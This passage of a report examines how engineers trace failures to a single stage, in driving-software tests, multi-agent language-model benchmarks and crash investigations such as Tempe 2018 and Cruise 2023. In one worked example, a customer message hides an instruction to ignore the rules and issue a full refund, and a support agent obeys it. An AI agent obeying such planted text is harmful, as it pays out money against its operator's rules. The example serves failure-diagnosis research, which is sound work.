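| A car is missing from the list | 5.20 times |
| The system is blind to part of the view | 4.92 times |
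| Positions are rotated, as if the camera had twisted | 2.52 times |
| The list includes a car that is not there | 2.23 times |
| The list arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Distances to the junction are wrong | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

The size of a fault, its direction and the car it affected mattered as much as the kind of fault. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, while rotating them to the left made no clear difference. Collisions became five or six times as likely when the missing or invented car was first or second in line, but when it was third, the odds fell to 0.24 times the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attributed these differences to the layout and timing of this one junction. A team that had tested only the third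 car could have concluded that missed detections were harmless.

The collision figures are fairly convincing because the odds of a collision rose as the researchers increased the probability of a fault from 1 to 50 per cent. At 1 and 5 per cent, the odds did not clearly differ from the baseline, and at 50 per cent they were 8.53 times as high. The figures in the table average over all these settings, including many crossings in which the fault never occurred, so they understate the danger of a fault that does occur. They are useful for comparing faults, but a team that wants a catch rate should count only the runs in which the fault occurred.

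Nascimento and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that the faults reduced the average closest distance to another car from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, which they treat as a hidden loss of safety. But the distance fell by 1.62 metres even at a fault probability of 1 per cent, almost as much as the 1.77 metres at 50 per cent. In half of the 1-per-cent settings, about 99 crossings in 100 should have had no fault, so the crossings with the injector on probably differed from the others in some way besides the faults.

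### Comparing stages by fault injection

Nascimento and colleagues injected every fault at the same point, so their experiment ranks the failure modes of perception but does not compare perception with the planner. Wang and colleagues instead took 100 simulated drives that Pylot had completed normally and added random errors to the output of one stage at a time. They repeated the experiment three times.

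Shifting points by up to 10 centimetres made 1 per cent of the drives fail when the points were on the forecast paths and 3 per cent when they were on the planned path. Errors of up to half a metre raised these figures to 17 and 31 per cent. The planner can compensate for some bad forecasts, but few stages come after it to correct a bad path.

The perception errors are harder to compare with these. When the researchers resized or moved the boxes around detected objects by up to 50 per cent, 19 per cent of drives failed. But there is no common scale for comparing a 50 per cent error in a box with a half-metre error in a path.

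Even with comparable errors, fault injection supplies only part of the risk formula. It measures how many failures get through and how bad they are, but not how often they happen in service. The injected errors also have to resemble real ones, because random errors that change from frame to frame are easier for the system to tolerate than missing the same person for three seconds.

The riskiest place for a fault can also change with the situation. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests driving software on its real hardware, found that sharp bends are particularly sensitive to faults in the control stage, because errors that late in the pipeline quickly cause failure. A team therefore needs to test many combinations of fault and situation, and these tests take time to prepare. *FaultGene* estimates that preparing them takes 12 hours by hand for each type of fault, or ten minutes if a language model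 writes them. For 20 types, using a language model would cut the total time from 440 hours to about 203, including the 200 hours needed to run the tests in either case.

### Testing without correct answers

Outside a simulator, a team may have thousands of hours of video and no labels. Metamorphic testing doesn't need labels because it checks whether an expected relation holds between two outputs. For example, adding artificial fog to a street image doesn't move the people in it, so the detector should list roughly the same people with and without the fog.

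Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects beside the track. When it reports a speed sign or a signal, it passes the image to one of five classifiers, which identifies what the sign or signal shows. The researchers took images from a public collection of railway scenes and corrupted them with fog, snow, blur and other effects. They recorded every stage's output on the original and corrupted versions of each image.

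A classifier passed if its answer stayed the same. The detector passed if everything it reported in the corrupted image was also in the original list, with the same label and nearly the same box. If any stage broke its rules, the whole test counted as a failure. The score for stage $i$, its failure contribution, is the share of failed tests in which that stage broke its rules:

$$FC_i = \frac{\text{failed tests in which stage } i \text{ deviated}}{\text{all failed tests}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

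The second formula rescales the scores to add up to 1, so that each is a share of the blame. For fog, Chowdhury and D'Souza report shares of 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. They conclude that the detector is particularly vulnerable to fog.

The fog shares add up to 0.85 instead of 1. The other classifiers cannot account for the rest, because the system never called them and their scores are zero. Across the ten kinds of corruption in the paper, the totals range from about 0.10 for one type of noise to 1.05 for changes in brightness. The figures cannot be the unscaled scores, because at least one stage deviates in every failed test, so those scores must add up to at least 1. They may be shares of all tests, failed or not, but the paper does not explain this. If so, they still show that the detector deviated more often than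 any other stage under every corruption, and that it deviated more often under brightness changes (0.50) than under fog.

The scores also measure change rather than harm. A detector that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog passes because its output is consistent. The detector's rules have a more serious gap. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign it found in clear weather, it breaks no rule, because every object it still reports was in the original list. When a test counts as a failure, the published algorithm does record that the system no longer called the speed-sign classifier, but it adds this to the classifier's score. The classifier would be blamed even though it never received the image.

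Chowdhury and D'Souza checked their method on three image classifiers that vote on the same picture. They predicted each classifier's accuracy from the share of consistent answers and compared the prediction with the classifier's actual accuracy.

| Classifier, from least to most accurate | Accuracy measured with labels | Accuracy predicted without labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 79.8% | 81.7% |
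| CustomCNN | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet18 | 83.1% | 84.9% |

The predictions were within two percentage points, which is useful for a method that needs no labels. VGG16 was slightly less accurate than CustomCNN, which the paper names as the worst of the three classifiers, but the two are so close that the mistake would matter little. The larger problem is that none of the classifiers depends on another's output, so the check cannot show whether the method traces a fault through a chain.

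Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their results as correlations, not proof of cause. A team could test for cause by combining the method with oracle substitution. If a classifier's answer changes in fog, engineers can rerun the classifier on the foggy image but replace the detector's box with the box it drew on the clear image. If this restores the original answer, the shifted box caused the change; otherwise, the fog affected the classifier itself.

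## How is the failing step found in a chain of language models or agents?

The shuttle's stages always run in the same order, and each passes on data in a fixed format, so engineers can easily correct or corrupt one stage's output. Many newer pipelines are chains of large language models, which take in and produce text. Engineers call a model an agent if it can also use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and choose its next action based on the results.

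Suppose the shuttle's operator uses four agents to plan each day's route. A reader summarises the city's notices about roadworks, and a route writer drafts a route from the summary. A checker compares the draft with the original notices, and a dispatcher sends it to the shuttle. One notice lists a closure of Mill Lane on Tuesday, but the reader writes Thursday in its summary. The route writer includes Mill Lane in Tuesday's route, the checker approves the draft, and on Tuesday morning the shuttle stops at a barrier.

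### What changes when the stages produce text

As with the photo captions, the team has no single right answer to compare a summary with or put in its place.

The order of work also varies between runs. A step is one entry in the log of a run, such as a message or a tool call. The same agent may act at steps 2, 9 and 14 of one run and only once in the next, so the team has to find both the agent and the step.

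Language models also pick their words partly at random. Operators can turn this randomness off, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the outputs of hosted models still vary, because rounding differs slightly with how the server groups requests. A rerun that succeeds after a correction might therefore have succeeded without it.

An error may surface many steps after it occurred. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), describes how one invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through later rounds, making its origin hard to find. According to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a person often needs several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one failure.

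### The decisive step

Researchers usually look for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ alone turns failure into success}\,\}$$

This is oracle substitution applied to one step of one run. In the Mill Lane case, either a correct summary or a correct verdict from the checker would have saved the run. The summary counts as the failing step under the definition because it came first, although the operator might find the checker easier to improve.

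The Who&When benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, tests whether language models can find the failing step. People read logs of failed multi-agent runs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and models then tried to find both from the log. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in about 14 per cent. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that, on 126 of these failures, picking a step at random was right 12 per cent of the time.

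### Accuracy on the 2026 benchmarks

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. In 2026, Liu, Xi and colleagues published *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with 12,326 labels that did not depend on anyone interpreting a log. They took a successful run, replayed it exactly up to some step, injected an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they kept only the injections that turned success into failure, so they knew which step was responsible.

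The table shows how often each method found the exact failing step. The figures for TracerTraj come from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest from Duan and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Best method trained on its labels | Best untrained language model | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Injected errors | 88.5% | 62.3% | 31.1% |
| TracerTraj | Partly injected errors | 63.3% | 32.7% | Not reported |
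| CatchBench, Who&When subset | Natural | 37.5% | 19.8% | 11.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% | 23.9% | 8.7% |

The untrained models that Duan and colleagues tested were fairly small and open, so stronger models might do better. But the trained method, RecordRoute, also did far worse on natural failures. It scores each log entry separately by its words and word fragments, then picks the highest-scoring entry. In tests on agent software absent from its training data, it found the injected error in 49.0 per cent of runs, while always choosing the last step would have found it in 49.4 per cent.

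Xu and Gao (2026) offer an explanation in *Auditing Failure Attribution*: the injected errors can evidently be recognised from their wording. They trained a simple classifier that also reads one step at a time, so it cannot notice when a step contradicts an earlier one. In one run, an agent declares a book ready to be put away, although an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. Recognising that error properly requires both steps. Yet the classifier found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another system.

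ALFAgent's runs contain a second clue. The agent's reasoning appears in the log up to the injected error and then stops, because of the way the benchmark's creators restarted the run. The last step with any reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two open language models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7 per cent. When they added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error itself unchanged, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, found the error in 58.8 and 57.2 per cent of runs before the change, and the added text lowered their accuracy by at most 9 points.

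The mix of failures in a benchmark can also affect which method looks best. On AFTraj, which contains both injected and natural errors, a word-based classifier found 66 per cent of the injected errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the injected errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones, and the two methods tied overall. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test was injected. Still, a team choosing a method should test it on natural failures from its own system.

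### Reading the log or running the chain again

In this research, a judge is a language model that reads a finished log and predicts which step failed. A judge takes little compute to run, but it can only infer what would have happened if that step had been different.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. They mention an earlier study in which failures to check work were also frequent in successful runs. They met a related problem when studying how harmful instructions reach agents. In a safety benchmark, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the first figure did not show that the route was especially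 dangerous.

Judges also disagree with one another. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families read 57 logs, 47 from failed runs and 10 from successful ones. All three gave exactly the same answer for only three logs. The GPT-6 judges almost always found a mistake in a failed run, but they also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

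The study then checked some of the blamed steps by letting the agent continue from the recorded state. If a step decided the outcome, the chance of success should be lower just after it than just before. The chance did not drop at 9 of the 12 steps blamed by a model or at 5 of the 10 blamed by a person. These samples are small, and an agent may recover from a real mistake, but the results give a team reason to test a judge's answer before acting on it.

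Letting an agent continue from intermediate steps can show where its chance of success drops, but only on some tasks. The agent in this study solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. On tasks it never solves, its chance of success is near zero from the start, so there is no drop to find. Only 21 tasks had success rates in the range the study considered informative. Replay also rebuilt only 70 of the 94 selected runs, because the others printed values that changed each time.

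A judge can do better if it can investigate the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which can run code and tests while it examines a failed software task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between its best version and human annotators was 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the annotators. The benefit of running code depended on the model. But AutoTriage sorts failures into categories, such as an agent's error or a defective task, which is easier than finding one step in a long log.

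### Causal Agent Replay, step by step

Shah developed Causal Agent Replay, which reruns an agent to find the step responsible for a failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation.

1. Record everything the agent had in front of it at each step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
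2. Choose a step, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the same model choose its action again.
3. Run on to the end many times, because each rerun can turn out differently.
4. Calculate the share of reruns that end badly, compare it with the original run and attach a confidence interval to the difference.
5. Repeat this for every step, then blame the latest one whose interval still excludes zero.

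Invented figures show why the last rule is necessary.

| Step chosen again | Bad refunds in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 |
| Decide to refund | 40 |
| Issue the refund | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

Repeating the lookup appears to help only because the agent then makes its decision again. Repeating only the steps after the decision does not fix the run. The decision is therefore the last step where repetition has an effect, which Shah calls the point of commitment.

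The point of commitment is not always the decisive step as defined above. If the checker in the Mill Lane case sometimes rejects the bad route on a second try, the point of commitment is the checker's verdict or a later step, while the decisive step is the reader's summary. The method can also miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If the support agent always obeyed the hidden instruction, all 100 reruns would end badly whichever step the team repeated. The team would then need another of Shah's interventions, such as forcing a different action, editing the earlier messages or switching to another model.

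Shah validated the method only on synthetic causal models, artificial processes with a known cause built in. In one with three steps, the method correctly picked the middle step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Shapley values gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and a third step almost none, for a total very close to the correct 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work when the cause is known, but they don't measure accuracy on real agents. The demonstrations also used simulated tools. With real ones, the reruns in the table could have paid out dozens of refunds.

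### When no single step is to blame

Suppose the operator has no checker but has a second reader for notices about bridges. The first reader gets the Mill Lane date wrong, and the second misses a weight limit further along the same route. If the team corrects only the date, the shuttle avoids Mill Lane but still reaches the bridge, and if it corrects only the weight limit, the shuttle still reaches the barrier. No single correction makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive step.

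Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, propose looking for minimal sets of repairs instead. Repairing everything in such a set restores success, but repairing only part of it does not. The two readers' errors form one set:

$$\{\text{date},\ \text{weight limit}\}$$

In the original case, with the checker, there are two sets, and repairing either is enough:

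$$\{\text{summary}\},\quad \{\text{checker's verdict}\}$$

A ranking of steps by blame would not show this difference, because two steps could tie for first place in both cases. But the operator needs to know whether to make one repair or two.

Testing every step and every pair of steps in a 30-step run means trying 30 single repairs and 435 paired repairs. Li and colleagues reduce this number with a diagram of which messages influenced which. They discard steps that could not have affected the failure, then test each remaining step alone. Next, they test pairs of steps only if the steps come from different agents that worked in parallel and whose results were later combined. They skip any pair containing a step whose repair alone fixed the failure.

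In 90 artificial cases, the method found the same sets as an exhaustive search, with an average of 25.3 reruns instead of 56.3. Testing only single steps missed every case that needed two repairs. The method also found all the right sets in 24 small arithmetic tasks carried out by real language-model agents.

The conditions were favourable because Li and colleagues had corrupted the messages themselves and so had the correct versions to put back. An operator would have to write them. The method also needs an almost complete diagram. When the researchers hid 10 per cent of the diagram's links, the share of cases with exactly the right sets fell from 100 to 55 per cent. The method also does not look for joint repairs in which one faulty step feeds the other, which may be common in a chain.

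### When the copy differs from the live run

Every replay method relies on the restored run starting in the state the original had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on an agent benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved a snapshot at each of 24 points, restored it and continued the run from there. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between the original and restored runs had to come from the restored environment.

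The copies were identical to the saved snapshots, and the five copies of each snapshot behaved identically at all 24 points. But they behaved differently from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

The cause was that the snapshot did not record the live run's position in the random stream, the sequence of numbers that the software uses to decide, among other things, when a tool fails. The live run had already used some of the sequence, so all five copies started from the same wrong position. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 points matched the live run at both failure rates.

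An error like this could lead a team to blame the wrong step. Suppose a map service failed during the original run, and the route writer fell back on an old map. The team corrects an earlier message, restores the snapshot and resumes the run. This time the map service works and the route is good. The team credits its correction, although the new run would have succeeded without it.

The experiment does not show how often this happens. The script retried failed tools, so every run ended with the same result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure the effect on agents controlled by language models. A team comparing only final results would therefore have missed the problem. Agreement between copies does not rule out the problem either, because the five copies agreed perfectly.

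Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure and publish how often an unedited restored copy agrees with the live run. They found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro. If a hosted model makes exact agreement impossible, they recommend doing many reruns with and without the change and showing that restored runs behave like live ones on average.

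### What a team can rely on today

A team can use a judge to list the steps to examine first. On CatchBench, the three steps that RecordRoute ranked highest included the labelled one 78 per cent of the time. Three random steps would include it 35 per cent of the time, because the logs average only about nine steps. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step. On TracerTraj, the best method of Jiang and colleagues got the agent right in 81 per cent of cases and the step in 63 per cent. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide whose instructions or tools to inspect. A team can also test the judge on some successful runs to see how often it reports a mistake that isn't there.

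Before repairing the suspected step, the team should test it by rerunning the chain. This requires complete logs, snapshots that include the random stream, and simulated versions of any tool that spends money or sends messages. In the Mill Lane case, the team could restore the state just after the reader's summary and continue from there 50 times with the wrong date and 50 times with the right one. If the shuttle avoids Mill Lane in 14 of the runs with the wrong date and 47 of the runs with the right one (invented figures), the date made a large difference. If it does so in 14 and 16 runs, the team should test other steps, and then pairs of steps.

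## What have accident investigations found about the stage that failed?

Accident investigators can't repeat a crash the way a team can rerun a chain of language models fifty times with one message corrected. They reconstruct it from recorded data, video and design documents, and sometimes simulate what a change would have done. Investigations of two collisions with pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, have produced unusually detailed accounts. The recall reports on Waymo's robotaxis are much shorter, but they cover more kinds of fault and describe the repairs.

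### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber had added its own driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo SUV. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

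| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
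| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

A learned stage normally classifies objects, and this one kept changing the woman's class. The changes were so harmful because the system discarded an object's tracking history, the record of where it had been, whenever its class changed. With only one position to go on, the system usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If her class stayed the same for a moment, the system assigned her a typical goal for that class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane is to continue along the lane.

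A more consistent classifier would therefore not have been enough. If the system had classified her as a bicycle throughout, it might have kept predicting that she would ride along the next lane. Even a correct label might not have saved her, because Uber's design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

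### The programmed delay

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had detected that something was in its path and that a collision was imminent. It still did not brake hard, because Uber had written rules against sudden braking.

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

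After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the SUV was travelling at $v_0 = 19.3$ m/s (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With full permitted braking from that moment, its speed on reaching the woman would have been

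$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. But this assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Under Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast braking could build up, the SUV would still have been going at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber would also have had to relax the limit and let the system brake when it could no longer avoid the collision.

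### The missing brake and the distracted operator

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, like the imaginary shuttle's, but the brake switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its brake switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman might have walked. The SUV avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, and because the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the brake was meant to work for pedestrians.

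The operator was the last safeguard. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She said she had been using the vehicle's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events. But the tablet had recorded no input from her for the previous 19 minutes, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show at the time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

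The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber put two people in each vehicle until late 2017, then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more vehicles.

As with the reader and the checker in the Mill Lane case, any one of several repairs might have been enough. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's brake would probably have saved the woman. Uber also reported that, in a simulation, a later version of its software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and stopped in time. By then, Uber had made the system keep an object's history when its class changed, added crossing mid-block as a possible goal and removed the one-second delay. Uber tested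 the new software as a whole, so the simulation doesn't show which of these changes would have mattered most.

### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to carry out a technical investigation, and published it in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

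Exponent considered the two movements separately. The car could hardly have avoided the first collision by reacting to her fall. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent says earlier braking might have made the collision less severe but did not calculate by how much.

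The car's learned predictor had earlier forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But when the system planned its own route, it checked only whether either of them would enter its path. It did not account for what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the woman either.

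A human driver would not have driven on, however. Exponent traced that second movement through several steps:

1. The car tracked the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Just before the second impact, its lidar (laser) sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
2. The collision detector looked up the latest tracked position to work out where the impact had occurred. That position was wrong, so it recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
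3. For a side impact of this kind, Cruise's rules called for a less drastic response than an emergency stop. The car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly. The system therefore did not accept its position as a place to stop, and moved forward.
5. The car briefly detected the woman's legs while she was underneath it, but did not classify or track them. It stopped only after its wheel-speed sensors showed that one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

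The intermittent classification, which was so harmful in Tempe, made no difference to the second movement, because Cruise's collision rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle, including unknown objects, as a pedestrian. The harmful error was in the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position. Even with that error, the car would probably have stayed where it was if its map had been correct, since it already met the location requirement.

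Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, and Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failures. Both accidents are therefore of the kind described earlier that ISO 26262 does not cover, in which a function causes harm although nothing has broken.

### What Waymo's recalls repaired

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it usually carries out recalls itself by updating their software or maps. It also has to file a report with the regulator, NHTSA. The repairs have varied, as six of these recalls show.

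One investigation concerned the predictor. In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. Waymo (2024) concluded that its system had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* also describes the danger as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. The collisions caused only minor damage, and Waymo began releasing new software nine days later.

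In another case, the vehicle detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, which left both the detector and the response unchanged. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

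In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to The Robot Report, the software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", which suggests that the fault lay in how the system valued the pole rather than in detecting it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles, the entire fleet at the time. WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024) reports that the recall improved the software's response to poles and updated the map to mark a hard edge between them and the road.

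The school-bus recall is an example of entanglement. Waymo had designed its vehicles not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no known problem with stopped school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The software then treated some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

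NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. The main remedy it describes changes the priorities so that staying put for a school bus comes before getting out of another vehicle's way. An engineer would blame the part that sets priorities if they looked only at the remedy, but the predictor if they looked only at what had changed since the summer.

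Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones involved several parts of its system. On 18 May 2026, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed how the system recognises construction zones and how it prioritises hazards. It also made its vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, and gave its remote staff more ability to help.

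Sometimes the published account doesn't identify the stage that failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions between Waymo vehicles and chains, gates and similar barriers. It attributes the collisions either to how the system detected these objects or to how it responded to them, and describes the remedy only as a software update. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions and Waymo told it about nine more, none of which injured anyone. Sixteen collisions would be enough to look for a pattern, but the report is too vague for outsiders to do so.

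A newer investigation concerns an accident similar to the invented one with the shuttle. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's notice opening the investigation (2026) describes the scene but makes no finding about the cause, so the case doesn't yet show whether any stage failed.

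### Was the learned stage the riskiest?

The table sorts the faults by kind. A dash means there is no clear evidence of that kind of fault. Waymo's four filings from 2025 and 2026 describe what the vehicles did, but not which components are learned and which are hand-written. The Waymo entries are therefore based on the assumption that recognition and prediction are learned and that priorities and responses are hand-written rules, which may be wrong.

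| Case | Learned error | Rule-based decision | Interface fault | Missing safeguard | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Delayed and limited braking | A new class erased the tracking history | Volvo's brake was off | Operator looked away |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Lost the woman's position | Pulled over instead of staying put | Collision detector relied on a wrong position; map label was wrong | No effective check for a person underneath | Nissan driver hit her first |
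| Waymo, towed pickup | Wrong prediction | — | — | — | — |
| Waymo, pole | — | Low damage score | Map lacked a hard road edge | — | — |
| Waymo, barriers | Possible | Possible | — | — | — |
| Waymo, school buses | New predictions led vehicles to conclude they were in the way | Put moving aside before staying stopped | New predictor did not suit an old rule | — | — |
| Waymo, flooded road | — | Slowed but did not stop | — | Operating limits allowed the road | — |
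| Waymo, construction zones | May have missed the zone | May have put other hazards first | — | Did not slow down enough when in doubt | Remote staff had limited means to help |

These cases don't support a general rule that the learned stage is the riskiest. Only the towed-pickup case points to a learned stage alone. In the flooded-road case, the system detected the danger and then responded wrongly. In both cases with severe harm, a perception error came early in the chain, but the written rules that acted on it led to a death in one case and a dragging in the other.

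By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's planner had the correct information that something was in the car's path, so the delay was the planner's own failure. Supporters of the claim could fairly reply that the classifier was dangerous partly because little else in the system could catch its failures, but that doesn't explain the delay. A team that had ranked Uber's stages by their error rates would have found the classifier and probably missed the delay, because the delay worked as designed.

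The comparison may also be biased against the rules. Investigators can read a rule and explain what was wrong with it, but they can seldom explain why a network classified a woman as a bicycle. Accident reports can therefore be more specific about rules even where the learned stage did more to cause the harm. Companies may also change a rule because it is quicker than retraining a model, so the stage they changed is not always the one that failed.

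### How far the accounts can be trusted

Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Uber supplied the record of classifications and simulated its own improved software. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the SUV's speed and movement with Volvo's separate recordings and found that they agreed. But Volvo's brake system was off and recorded nothing about what it would have detected.

Exponent relied on data from Cruise and says it can't guarantee their accuracy or completeness. It also had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Large parts of the public version of its report are blacked out. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the collision, draws mostly on Exponent's report and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, so its agreement with them about what the car did is not independent confirmation.

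Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not discuss General Motors' internal discussions. These limitations matter more for the report's account of people's decisions than for its account of the sequence of events inside the car.

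The cases are also few, all from road vehicles, and far from a random sample. The two most detailed are known because a person died or was severely injured, and the others because Waymo issued a recall. Errors that a later stage or an operator caught seldom lead to a public report. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's vehicles had driven the same test route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The accident report doesn't show how often the system misclassified those people, or how often an operator braked for them. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate from one fatal encounter how often the classifier failed or how often its errors were caught.

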